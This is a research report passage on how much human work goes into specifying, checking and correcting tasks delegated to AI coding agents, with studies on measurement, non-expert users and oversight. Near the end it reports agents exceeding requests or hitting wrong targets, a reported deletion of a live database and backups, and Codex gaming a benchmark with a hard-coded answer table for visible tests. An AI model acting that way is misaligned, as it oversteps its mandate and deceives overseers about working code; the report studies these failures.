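A check helps with misreadings if it draws on something other than the agent's interpretation. Even short examples with known answers do this. One old mailing list that left out a refunded customer would expose the agent's mistake about "paid". Published standards also work. Haeri and Ghelichi tried six tasks whose unusual cases came from documents such as the standard for book numbers. Test writers who had the relevant rules caught every bug, while those without them caught 32%.

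A second reader can help too, but another copy of the same model may make the same assumption. Haeri and Ghelichi used a function that turns positive whole numbers into spreadsheet column names, so that 1 becomes A. Three test writers, working independently and without the rules, each tried 0 and decided that it should cause an error, but the reference program returned an empty name. Eight independent sets of tests combined still missed many bugs. Each extra copy adds little to *d* if they all tend to misread the same way. The manager's colleague is a better second reader because he remembers a mailing that went wrong.

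The delegator can also try a working version, as Brooks recommended. This helps with requirements she would recognise but couldn't have listed, but it works less well for faults she can't see. In *The Observability Gap*, Wang and Wang (2026) studied an agent that built three-dimensional scenes while people commented only on the resulting images. They argue that feedback on output alone fails for coding agents.

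In the SWE-Journey case, the product manager was uneasy about the result but couldn't identify a specific change to request. The agent said it had tested the program, so the product manager accepted it.

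## How specification burden could be measured

Specification burden has no standard measure. Most benchmarks report only how often an agent succeeds, but *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that two agents can earn the same score while making very different demands on their users. One may succeed from a rough request, while the other may need a detailed specification, repeated reminders and many corrections. Researchers could measure that difference by counting the hours users spend and the corrections they make, by recording how much detail an agent needs and what information its specification lacks, or by comparing expert users with novices.

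### Hours of human work

The most direct measure compares the human time a delegated task takes with the time the same task would take by hand:

burden = (time specifying + time testing + time correcting) / time by hand.

Suppose the manager who wants a customer list spends 10 minutes on her request, her colleague spends 30 minutes writing tests, and she spends 8 minutes checking and correcting the result. If she would need two hours to make the list herself, the burden is 48/120, or 40%.

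Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen (2026) timed some of this work in *Beyond the Prompt* by recording the screens of ten experienced developers as they used an agent to add features to an unfamiliar web application. They sorted the developers into four groups by how many tests their code passed and how well they could explain it. Depending on the group, writing prompts took 10.6% to 17.5% of a session, or at most about 24 minutes, and watching the agent work took 11.3% to 38.0%. These figures leave out most of the specifying, because the researchers had already written a document describing what each feature should do, along with 136 tests that the developers could run.

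Reviewing can take longer than prompting. In *Screen Reader Programmers in the Vibe Coding Era* (2025), programmers who use screen readers spent an average of 7.5 minutes on prompts and 11.7 minutes reviewing the assistant's responses, out of 43.9 minutes of programming. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026), Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners and studied online discussions and code repositories. Practitioners told them written specifications made agents more reliable but added to the work of planning and review.

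Anyone using this measure has to decide which minutes count. In *Exploring the Challenges and Opportunities of AI-assisted Codebase Generation* (2025), people spent an average of 1 minute 36 seconds on each prompt for short tasks and 2 minutes 30 seconds for long ones. They paused for 51% of that time on short tasks and 38% on long ones, so a researcher who counted only typing would miss much of the thinking. Waiting is harder to classify, because a delegator who can leave the room while an agent works loses much less time than one who watches it. In *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), the tool was generating code for a quarter of all recorded time, and people did something productive during only 13% of that generation time.

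The time by hand is even harder to establish, because people rarely do the same job twice. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) compared similar jobs instead, by randomly deciding whether developers could use AI on each of 246 real issues. They took 19% longer with AI, including the time they spent writing code themselves. The tools were far weaker than current agents, so that figure is now mainly of historical interest. But the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a reason to distrust any measure that relies on people guessing how long they would have taken without it.

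Some estimates rely on a model's guess. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026) lists figures from a report by Anthropic (2026) on how people used Claude that February. The average task would have taken a person an estimated 183.8 minutes alone and took 14.3 minutes with AI, or about 8% as long, but nobody timed either. About 12% of tasks in the same data are classed as ones the person couldn't have done alone, so they have no unaided time for comparison. *SWE-chat* (2026) avoids the problem by measuring effort per 100 lines of code that users keep, but this makes a needlessly long program seem to require less effort.

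OpenAI's benchmark of professional work shows how much the missing hours could matter. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts from 44 occupations turn their own work into tasks. On a subset of 220 tasks, the experts reported needing an average of 404 minutes by hand, and other experts took 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. Suppose an expert tries the model once and does the whole job herself if its work isn't better than a human's. The paper gives her expected time as

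T = M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's time, R is the review time, w is the chance that the model's work is better, and H is the time by hand. For GPT-5, w was 39% and M was about 4.5 minutes, so T is about 360 minutes. That is 1.12 times as fast as working alone, although GPT-5 produced its attempt 90 times as fast as a person.

The formula has no term for writing the request. If that takes W minutes, the expert saves

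wH − M − R − W ≈ 44 − W minutes.

She would therefore have lost time by delegating to GPT-5 if the request took more than about 44 minutes to write. With a model that did better work 80% of the time, the limit would rise to about three and a half hours if the other durations stayed the same. The tasks come with all their context, but Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that working out the context often takes effort in real jobs.

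No study of current agents seems to measure both how long people spend on requests, tests and corrections and how long the same work takes by hand. Nobody seems to have timed people writing tests for an agent to work from, either.

### Success against detail

Researchers could also give an agent specifications with different amounts of detail and plot its success rate against the amount of detail. The burden could then be the least detail the agent needs to achieve, say, 90% of its success rate with the full specification. A curve that starts high and stays flat means the agent needs little detail.

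Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, measured three points on such a curve with people writing the specifications. They asked 72 people trained in software requirements to produce a small Python program with GPT-4o, such as one that suggests meeting times. A third could start prompting at once. Another third first filled in a short template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, constraints and acceptance conditions. The rest used a longer template that also asked for properties that must always hold, forbidden behaviour, unusual cases and rules for breaking ties.

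The short template reduced failures on hidden tests by only 8.7%, while the longer one reduced them by 47.2%. Part of the benefit may have come from the template itself, because a heading such as "edge cases" reminds people to think of some. People without the longer template overestimated how correct their programs were by about 23 percentage points, so they would probably have stopped correcting them too early. Onagh and Nayebi measured correctness, kinds of failure and confidence, but not writing time, so we can't tell from their results whether the longer template was worth the effort.

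*GDPval* provides a rare comparison outside programming. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to an average of 42% of their original length by removing directions to particular data in the reference files, advice on how to approach the problem, and detailed formatting requirements. Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse on the shorter requests, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The paper shows the size of the drop only in a chart, and the experiment used an earlier version of the tasks, so its scores don't match the main results. Because the researchers removed all three kinds of detail together, the experiment can't show which of them GPT-5 needed most.

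The main weakness of these curves is that their horizontal axis is specification length. Length is easy to measure, but *RealSWE* found that some kinds of detail help far more than others. Smékal wrote two short specifications for the same xarray bug, with 129 and 166 tokens. One tells the user's story and the other lists requirements and success criteria, but a curve based on length would put them almost side by side.

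A curve can also stay flat while the agent does extra work to make up for a thin specification, as in Smékal's experiment, where only the cost clearly changed. Each curve applies to only one agent and one set of tasks, so it has to be redrawn when either changes.

### Missing information, in bits

A measure from information theory puts different experiments on the same scale. If an agent succeeds on a request with probability *p*, the information still missing is

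−log₂(*p*) bits.

Suppose a request has eight equally likely interpretations and the agent picks one at random. It succeeds one time in eight, so the request is missing three bits of information, which the answers to three yes-or-no questions could supply.

In AM-Bench, agents succeeded in 12.5% of runs when the goal was missing, which corresponds to three bits. With the full specification they succeeded in 76.5% of runs, which corresponds to 0.39 bits. The difference, 2.61 bits, is the amount attributed to the goal. Huang and colleagues estimated that answers to the agents' questions would raise success to 36.6%, so those answers would have been worth about 1.55 bits.

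By comparison, realistic requests in *RealSWE* lowered the average success rate from about 46.8% to 40.4%. The loss was only 0.21 bits because the code made up for most of the missing details.

But the formula treats every failure as a wrong guess, even when the task is too hard for the agent. Averaging across tasks can also be misleading. If an agent always succeeds on one task and never on another, its average success rate is 50%, or one bit, which describes neither task.

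The measure breaks down for missing constraints, because none of the 2,880 runs in that part of AM-Bench succeeded and −log₂(0) is infinite. Yet a delegator could often have supplied the missing rule in a sentence. The number of bits reflects how unlikely the agent is to guess what she wants, which can be very different from how hard it is for her to write it down.

Monperrus suggests a simpler check, which is to give the same specification to two engineers or two independent models and compare how their programs behave. This doesn't require knowing the right answer, and any difference shows something the specification left open. But the check can miss gaps because two models may make the same wrong assumption, as Haeri and Ghelichi's test writers did with spreadsheet columns.

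### Questions and corrections

A delegator can also count how often she has to step in before she accepts the work:

interventions = questions answered + corrections made.

*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues for measures of this kind, such as the number of turns an agent needs to work out what its user wants. Wu and colleagues reconstructed 109 tasks from recorded coding sessions and had a model play the original user, intervening only when the agent's work required it. Their measure, User Correction, counts explicit corrections and gives less weight to nudges. Stronger agents generally succeeded more often and needed fewer corrections.

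Human interventions are easy to count in real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's staff went from intervening 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 to 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) measures both the number and the length of the user's replies, because a reply can be anything from a single word to a page of new requirements. On coding tasks, a model that had learned to anticipate users' responses needed 22% fewer replies and 17% less text from the user than a version trained only on the task. These figures exclude conversations that ended without any feedback, so they don't show how often the model got everything right the first time.

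Some interventions have little to do with specification. In a large sample of interruptions, Anthropic found that 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and only 5% changed the requirements.

Counting corrections can make a careless delegator look like one with a very good agent. A manager who doesn't notice the refunded customers in her list makes no corrections, so her count is zero. People new to Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns, and experienced users did so in about 9%. The experienced users were also more likely to let Claude act without approving each step, so they may have been better at noticing when to step in. The count should therefore be paired with an independent check of the work.

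### Experts and novices

Specifying takes skill and knowledge as well as time, and one way to detect this is to compare different people using the same agent:

gap = success rate of experts − success rate of novices.

A large gap between experts' and novices' success rates suggests that the agent depends on things that experts know and novices don't. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and had Claude rate how much each user seemed to know about the task. Sessions ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time for novices and 28% to 33% of the time for users rated intermediate or higher, a gap of 13 to 18 percentage points. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work and similar estimated value, which reduces the chance that experts did better because they chose easier jobs.

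The rating is partly circular, though. Claude rated expertise from the same transcripts, partly by how precisely the user gave directions, so a user who wrote a good specification was more likely to count as an expert. Experts may also be better at checking and correcting the agent's work, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the specification alone.

A cleaner test would classify people as experts or novices beforehand, for example by profession. Both groups would write specifications for the same tasks, and the same agent would attempt them all without further help. Any gap in the agent's results between the groups would then have to come from what they wrote. The gap alone could still mislead, because it would be zero both when the agent needs no expertise from its user and when it fails for everybody.

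### Can credit be divided?

These measures of burden don't show how much credit the specification's writer deserves. One could try to estimate that by counting decisions. Anthropic found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. But a count gives the same weight to choosing a file to edit as to deciding who qualifies as a customer.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a well-known method in game theory for dividing a joint result among participants. Each participant's share is the average improvement in the result when it joins, taken over every possible order in which the participants could join one at a time. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) explains that this is the only division that satisfies four fairness conditions, one of which is that the shares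 add up to the difference between the result with everyone and the result with no one.

If *v* is the success rate with a given set of participants, the agent's share alongside one other participant is

½ [*v*(agent) − *v*(nobody)] + ½ [*v*(both) − *v*(other)].

The following calculation is this report's own and uses the results of Huang and colleagues. It divides credit between the agent and the statement of the goal by averaging what each adds when counted first and when counted second. The agent scores 76.5% with the goal statement and 12.5% without it, and a goal statement without an agent scores zero. The agent therefore adds 12.5 points if counted first and 76.5 if counted second, for an average of 44.5. The goal statement adds 0 points if counted first and 64 if counted second, for an average of 32. The agent would get 58% of the credit and the goal statement 42%.

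The same calculation for the constraints gives quite different results depending on whether the score measures completion or success, which requires both completing the task and following the rules.

| Missing part | Score | Agent without it | Agent with it | Agent's share | Missing part's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Success | 12.5 | 76.5 | 44.5 | 32.0 |
| Constraints | Success | 0.0 | 76.5 | 38.25 | 38.25 |
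| Constraints | Completion | 77.5 | 77.0 | 77.25 | −0.25 |

The constraints' share of the credit depends on how the same runs are scored. Their share is exactly half when the runs are scored by success, but slightly negative when they are scored by completion, because agents finished a little more often without the constraints. A manager who cares whether the agent opened protected files would choose the success score, while one who only wants the finished work would choose the completion score.

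When two participants achieve nothing separately, the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit, regardless of how much effort went into each. A one-sentence rule about protected files would therefore get as much credit as an agent that worked for hours, and a two-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis would get as much as everything that went into finding the proof.

The answer also depends on what would happen without the agent. A goal statement can't complete tasks by itself, but its writer might be able to. Suppose the writer is treated as the other participant and could do the tasks by hand, also with a 76.5% success rate. Her share rises to 70.25 points and the agent's falls to 6.25, even though neither has become better or worse at the work.

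Separate shares for each part of the specification cannot be added up either. The same method gives 28.55 points to the context, 32 to the goal and 38.25 to the constraints. These total 98.8, which exceeds the 76.5 points available even before any are credited to the agent. Each calculation credits one part with improvements that also needed the others. Dividing the credit properly among the three parts and the agent would require results with two or three parts missing at once, and AM-Bench removed only one at a time.

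Similar difficulties arise with images. *Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI* (2024) used Shapley values to divide rewards between artists and the image model Stable Diffusion, scoring each combination of contributors by how closely its images resembled the final result. The estimates were often skewed towards the model, and a different scoring method could have produced a different split.

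Credit can therefore be divided, but only after someone has chosen what counts as success and what to assume would have happened otherwise. People who disagree about credit will usually disagree about those choices too, so a single percentage is unlikely to settle the argument.

### What a capability claim should report

It would be more useful for people who publish claims about agents to describe the human contribution. Readers could then judge it for themselves. At a minimum, a claim should report:

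1. Who wrote the specification, including the tests and any reference implementation, and how much of it an agent drafted.
2. How long people spent writing it, and how long the task would have taken by hand, with a note of whether anyone measured these times or only estimated them.
3. Which tests, documents and programs existed before the work began.
4. Which corrections people made afterwards, how long these took, and whether they told the agent something new about the answer or only that it was wrong.

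Someone who sees only the finished specifications could easily credit people with far more specifying than they did. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examined student projects that were supposed to start from written specifications. In six of them, an agent had committed every specification to the repository. The researchers found 27 prompts asking an agent to write a specification. The shortest was "you can write the spec", and the median length was 120 words.

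Much of this information takes little effort to provide. The session record already contains the requests and corrections, and a project's history usually shows which tests came first. The exception is hours, which somebody has to write down at the time. Faulkner's account of rebuilding Next.js comes close to what is needed, since it covers his planning time, the existing tests and how he corrected the agent.

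For the customer list, the report could be short. The manager wrote the request in 10 minutes, and her colleague spent 30 minutes on tests. No tests existed before, but he drew on his memory of an earlier mailing. The manager corrected the agent once, which took 8 minutes. She estimates the job would have taken her two hours by hand.

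## What non-experts leave out when they delegate

The manager who wants a customer list knows her own business, even if she forgets to mention refunds. Delegating is harder when she lacks the knowledge that a good specification requires. Suppose she next asks an agent for an app where her staff can keep customer records. She has never commissioned software before, and her request could go wrong in three ways.

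She may not know what she wants. She can't say whether staff should look customers up by name or by latest order, because she has never watched anyone use such an app. She may also not know that there are choices to make, such as whether the app erases a deleted record immediately or keeps it for a month in case of a mistake, and whether all staff can see customers' details. If these questions don't occur to her, the agent will decide them. Finally, she may be unable to judge the result. She can click through the app and see that it works, but she can't tell whether a stranger could download the records.

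Experienced developers write sparse requests too, as *RealSWE* found, but they can usually answer a technical question and inspect the code.

### What beginning programmers left out

Early evidence comes from *StudentEval* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023), which studied 80 students who had taken exactly one programming course. Each student saw a small function's name and inputs, along with a few tests and their expected answers, and described the function in English to an early OpenAI model. The software tested the model's code and showed any failures to the student, who could then try again or move on.

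The 48 problems resembled the students' coursework, so the students should have been able to write the code themselves. An expert's description had produced working code for every problem. But the students' first descriptions succeeded only 187 times out of 637 (29%). They succeeded another 185 times after further attempts.

In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) used the same prompts to test whether the students had chosen the wrong words or left out information. To test the wording, they replaced technical terms with near-synonyms, such as "integer" with "whole number", and had newer models write the code again. Some loose terms, such as "print" in place of "return", made the results worse, but replacing students' loose terms with standard ones did not reliably improve them.

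To test how much the information in a description mattered, the researchers listed the facts each problem's description needed and followed 303 sequences of student attempts. A student's last description succeeded 86% of the time when it contained all of those facts and 40% of the time when at least one was missing.

One problem was to add up a grocery bill with tax. In one test the items cost 14.43 and the tax was 7%, so the total was 15.4401, but the expected answer was 15.44. Students had to tell the model to round the total, and most did so after seeing the test fail. Others kept rewording what they had already said. Across all the problems, students whose edits led back to an earlier wrong result eventually succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 72% for the rest.

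Models have since improved so much that these success rates are only of historical interest. The finding about information has held up better. *InteractWeb-Bench* (2026) tested agents that build websites and found that they cope better with noisy requests than with missing information. They tended to write extra code to cover the gaps when they could have asked. The students also had tests that showed them something was missing, which few delegators have.

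### Programming skill and knowledge of the job

A more recent experiment used a much better model, Claude Sonnet 4. In *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) had 100 university students create or extend small web apps by prompting alone, with the code hidden. The students could try a finished sample of each app, and the software showed them whether they had missed any of its features. They therefore knew what to ask for, and mainly had to describe it and check the result. They still averaged only 45% of the maximum score, although their time was limited.

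Students' results correlated with their scores on a computer science test (*r* = 0.39) and on an essay (*r* = 0.29). Squaring these correlations shows that computer science scores account for about 15% of the variation in results, and essay scores for about 8%. After the researchers adjusted for general reasoning ability, only the correlation with computer science remained statistically significant. All the students had taken an introductory computer science course, so the study can't show how people with no training would do.

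Anthropic's usage data suggest that a programming background matters less. Among Claude Code sessions that produced code, people in software jobs achieved verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers slightly outperformed it.

Users' knowledge of the task made more difference. By Anthropic's definition, an accountant who has never used Python is an expert if she can tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script has to enforce, and notices when it mishandles an unusual case. Users rated as novices gave up without any code in 19% of sessions that ran into trouble, compared with 5% to 7% for other users.

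The two studies are compatible. Everyone in the experiment was describing an unfamiliar app, so knowing a profession helped little. People who use Claude Code choose their own tasks, often in a field they know well.

However, the accountant's expertise in the reconciliation rules may not extend to handling deleted records. Anthropic's measure relies on evidence in the session, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's approval, so a session could easily count as a success despite a mistake of this kind that neither Claude nor the user noticed.

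### Do agents widen the gap between users?

Hao Wang, a researcher at Red Hat, argues in *The Next Bottleneck for Coding Agents Isn’t Code* (2026) that coding agents "amplify differences in a user's ability to specify, evaluate, and steer." He reasons that agents have made it easier to write software but not to decide what it should do. In a traditional project, a product manager helps the client clarify her goals, and engineers then look for problems in the specification. A non-technical user who goes straight to an agent gets neither. The agent fills the gaps with something that works but may not be what she wanted.

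Wang's data come from a July 2025 survey of 791 professional developers by the technology company Fastly. Among senior developers, 32% said AI had generated more than half of the code they shipped, compared with 13% of juniors. Seniors were also more likely to say AI made them "a lot faster" (26% compared with 13%).

This is weak support for his claim. Everyone surveyed was a professional, and METR's experiment showed that developers can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. More importantly, a gap between people who use agents doesn't show that agents widened it. That requires a comparison with the gap when nobody has an agent:

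change in gap = (expert − novice, with agents) − (expert − novice, without agents).

If an engineer would succeed at a job 90% of the time by hand and 95% with an agent, while a non-programmer goes from 0% to 50%, the gap between them shrinks from 90 points to 45. The gap among professionals, who could all do the job before, could still grow. In Anthropic's data, both software workers and everyone else improved over seven months, but the five-point difference between them did not change.

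Wang's explanation of the remaining differences is more convincing. If the agent can write the code for anyone, differences in results will depend more on how well people specify and check the work.

### When the delegator can't check the work

People without programming experience seem to know that AI-written code can be faulty. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 people who build software by prompting, divided equally between non-developers, novices and professionals. All three groups thought the code could be clean and well structured, but was often fragile and could look correct despite deeper problems.

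The groups differed more in how they responded. About 45% of professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only people who said they never did were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely than professionals to respond to an error by prompting again instead of debugging, and to give up because they couldn't understand the code. In an earlier study of programming sessions, described in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), one user pasted in 31 error messages in a row.

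Fawzy and colleagues relied on self-reports, and whether someone is labeled a developer may matter less than practice. The difference between developers and non-developers was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for how long and how much people had used the tools, and how much they coded without AI. People who coded more without AI checked its work more often. But 46% of the non-developers never coded without it, so they may get little of the practice that would help them judge its work.

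### Asking smaller questions

An agent could help by asking questions that a non-expert can answer. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, built a system that turns a short request into a requirements document:

1. The user makes a request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform".
2. A model arranges the decisions in a tree with five main branches, including core functions, business rules and the design of the user's experience.
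3. For each small topic, the model asks the user to choose between options or rank them. She can also answer that she doesn't know or doesn't care.
4. The model summarises her answers and revises the rest of the tree to fit them.
5. After the last topic, a model writes the document.

The researchers tested this on 37 cases based on real websites. For each site, one model wrote a requirements document, and another played a non-expert user who wanted what it described. The table shows the share of these requirements that the final document met.

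| Model that wrote the document | Coding agent, no questions | Open-ended conversation | Small questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The paper's headline improvement of 54% is Gemini's gain over open-ended conversation. Compared with asking no questions, the gain was 39% for GPT-5, 19% for Gemini and about 4% for Claude. Open-ended conversation made the documents worse for two of the three models, so the form of the questions seems to matter. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.5 build websites from some of the documents. The same model judged that the sites met 65.6% of the requirements with the small questions and 33.8% with no questions.

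The experiment follows a method for studying how people can supervise AI systems more capable than they are. A non-expert guides a model through a task, and an expert then judges the result. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test in which people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did better than both the model alone and people without it.

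Zhou and colleagues tested their system with only one real non-expert, on ten cases, and gave that person the requirements. The simulated users also answered from a finished document. The experiment therefore shows that small questions can draw out what people already want, but not that such questions help people work out what they want. The researchers also warn that the system can amplify an early misunderstanding, because each answer shapes the later questions.

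Questions can also reveal a choice the user hadn't noticed. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks yes-or-no questions about a program's design and gives the case for each answer. In the paper's invented example, a conference organiser wants to restrict who can see what on a page about a submitted paper. An ordinary agent gives him a long plan that includes hiding reviewers' names from authors, and he approves it without noticing that it lets reviewers see authors' names. With Aporia, a question about reviewers' names reminds him that he wants to hide authors' names too.

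In the example, however, Aporia never asks whether administrators should be able to see everything, and the organiser has to think of that himself. In a study, 14 programmers had a more accurate idea of what their code did when they used Aporia than when they used an ordinary planning agent. People who can't program might benefit more than programmers because they miss more of these choices, or they might benefit less because they can't follow the questions.

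Answering many questions is tiring, so it helps if an agent can infer some of the answers. In *Turning Intent into Specifications*, Wang, Han and colleagues tested this ability with 50 software projects and 48 simulated users. Each project had 80 design questions, such as whether users can recover deleted files from a trash folder, only through an administrator, or not at all. An agent could ask the user up to ten questions before predicting all of the user's choices. Google's Gemini CLI stopped asking early in 17% of runs, while Claude Code used nearly all its questions.

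The researchers' own agent, Buddy, studies the user's past conversations and has three simulated versions of her make each choice. If all three confidently agree, Buddy accepts their answer. Otherwise, it may ask the real user. In a second test, the specifications Buddy wrote scored 4.28 out of 5 on average, and Claude Code's scored 4.24. Buddy asked far fewer questions, so its main benefit was saving the user's time.

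When it writes a specification, Buddy considers only choices that relate to something in the user's proposal. This keeps the project from growing, but if the manager's request for a records app doesn't mention deletion, Buddy might never raise it. Some questions also assume too much knowledge. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who, when asked about the automated systems that test and release software, replies, "I don't think I use any of those things." The manager could probably say whether her staff should be able to undo a deletion, but not which backup system the app should use.

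### What people can build anyway

Many people's only choice is between an imperfect app and none. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a woman trained in educational management who had no background in software but, like the accountant, knew the job that the software was for. Working in Romanian during an online AI course, she wrote a specification for an app to manage school trips, had Google's tool build it, tested it and corrected its bugs. She ended up with a program for a real problem at her workplace without a programmer's help, though one success doesn't show how many others give up.

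In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, non-developers agreed more strongly than professionals that prompting let them build software they couldn't have built otherwise. About 65% of the non-developers used it for hobbies or creative projects, and only 17% for software used in production at work, so many of their mistakes probably did little harm. That may change as companies sell agents to people who don't program. Anthropic launched one, Cowork, in January 2026, and the head of Claude Code told Fortune (2026) that the aim was to make such work easier for non-programmers.

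People can also improve an agent's work without reading its code. In *VibeJam* (2026), 13 students working with an agent built 22 websites that were better than those the agent built alone. Their games were more enjoyable, more creative and better styled, all qualities that any player can judge.

A delegator can also learn what she wants from a working draft, as Brooks argued. If the manager watches her staff use the first version of the records app, she will soon see whether they search by name or by order. She may learn about deletion when somebody erases a customer's record by accident, which does little harm during a week's trial with made-up data. She is less likely to learn who else can see the data, because an app that exposes it to strangers can look the same on her screen as one that doesn't.

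## Oversight when the instructions are incomplete

The manager who wanted a records app never said that strangers mustn't be able to download her customers' details. She probably won't check for this either, because someone who thinks of testing for a problem would usually have thought of mentioning it. Oversight therefore usually misses what the specification leaves out. The agent doesn't know the rule, tests written from the request don't cover it, and a reviewer who compares the app with the request finds nothing wrong. This is how agents in AM-Bench could finish their work while breaking rules that nobody had given them. A delegator who doesn't know what she wants, doesn't know which choices exist or can't judge the result is especially unlikely to notice the problem.

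People also miss problems that they have the skills to find. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent sometimes wrote correct code, sometimes made a mistake that failed automatic checks, and sometimes made one that passed them. Participants readily noticed the mistakes that failed the checks but often missed those that passed, while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the mistake but misread it. Automatic checks almost always miss a breach of an unwritten rule, because none of them tests for it.

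### Acting on a guess

An agent with a vague request can ask what the user meant, or it can pick an interpretation and act. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice with UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of 69 families of server-administration tasks, such as deleting old branches of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. The researchers based each family on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behaviour of a tool. They also describe a 2026 accident at PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental businesses rely on. An agent was reportedly doing a job in the company's test environment when it deleted the live database and its backups.

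Each family has 32 versions of the request, which differ in three ways:

- The intended action has four levels of clarity.
- The target has four levels of certainty, from the full name of one object to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several.
- The possible damage has two levels. The action affects either a contained system or a shared one, where a mistake spreads and nobody can undo it.

This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 versions per family and 2,208 requests in all. The system and the correct action stay the same within a family. After each run, software compares the system with its earlier state to check whether the agent changed the wrong object or did more than the task required, for example by using a more destructive command. The table shows percentages of all runs, and a single run can include both errors.

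| Harness and model | Correct and nothing more | Wrong target | More than asked | Either error | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 15.8% | 26.0% | 27.9% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 20.3% | 31.0% | 32.2% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8% | 31.8% | 44.4% | 46.3% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 13.1% | 24.9% | 27.0% | 44.5% |
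| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 24.3% | 31.4% | 32.6% | 31.8% |

In many runs the agent stopped without changing anything. When it did act, it made at least one of these errors 55.8% to 67.8% of the time. DeepSeek V4 had the most successes and the most errors because it acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked.

Vagueness about the target reduced success the most. When a request named its target exactly, agents did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time. With the vaguest targets, this fell to 8.6%, and agents changed the wrong object 75.1% of the time. Vagueness about the action had a smaller effect, reducing success from 50.9% to 29.4%. The possible damage had almost no effect on whether agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs when the system was contained and 64.0% when it was shared.

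The agents asked somewhat more often as the target became less certain, but hardly more often as the consequences of a wrong guess became worse. A delegator can't rely on such an agent to be more careful when more is at stake.

How often agents did more than asked also depended on the kind of system. On tasks that change one self-contained object, such as a branch or a file, they did so in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs, depending on the category. The rate was 59.8% for tasks that control deployments and traffic, and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring tasks, where changing a shared setting affects much more than the named target.

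These figures come from unattended agents using models well behind the best current ones. Ji and colleagues turned off approval for individual commands, and only one action counts as correct in each task. A company whose staff approve commands should have a lower accident rate than these percentages.

### Passing the visible tests

A written rule can also go unchecked. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured how much a good test score can miss. This Weco AI benchmark is separate from the project of the same name by Hao Wang, the Red Hat researcher who argues that agents amplify differences between users.

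Weco's SpecBench has 30 tasks, from a small program that reads data files to an entire operating system kernel. The agent gets a written description and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. Held-out tests then combine the same features, as a real user would. For a database program, the visible tests separately check joining two tables, grouping the rows and filtering the groups, while a held-out test does all three in one query. The description already requires such combinations to work, so the held-out tests add no new rules. The researchers measure

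gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on held-out tests.

A program that fully meets the description has no gap between its scores on the visible and held-out tests. Agents nearly always did well on the visible tests, but one database program that passed all of them passed only 35% of the held-out tests. It handled each feature in separate code that couldn't pass on the information the next feature needed.

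The gap tends to grow with the length of the task, which Zhao and colleagues measure by the lines of code in a reference program. They found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, rises by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in length. That works out to about 8 points for each doubling. The trend is loose (*R*² = 0.21), so length doesn't reliably predict the gap in any single run. Still, the largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

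One likely reason is that features can interact in many more ways as a program grows. Ten features form 45 pairs, and 100 features form 4,950. A test suite with one test per feature therefore covers a shrinking share of what the program has to do.

The most extreme example came from Codex, which had to write a C compiler. It built a 2,900-line table of answers to the visible tests, which passed 97% of those tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, it had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The software managing the run chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

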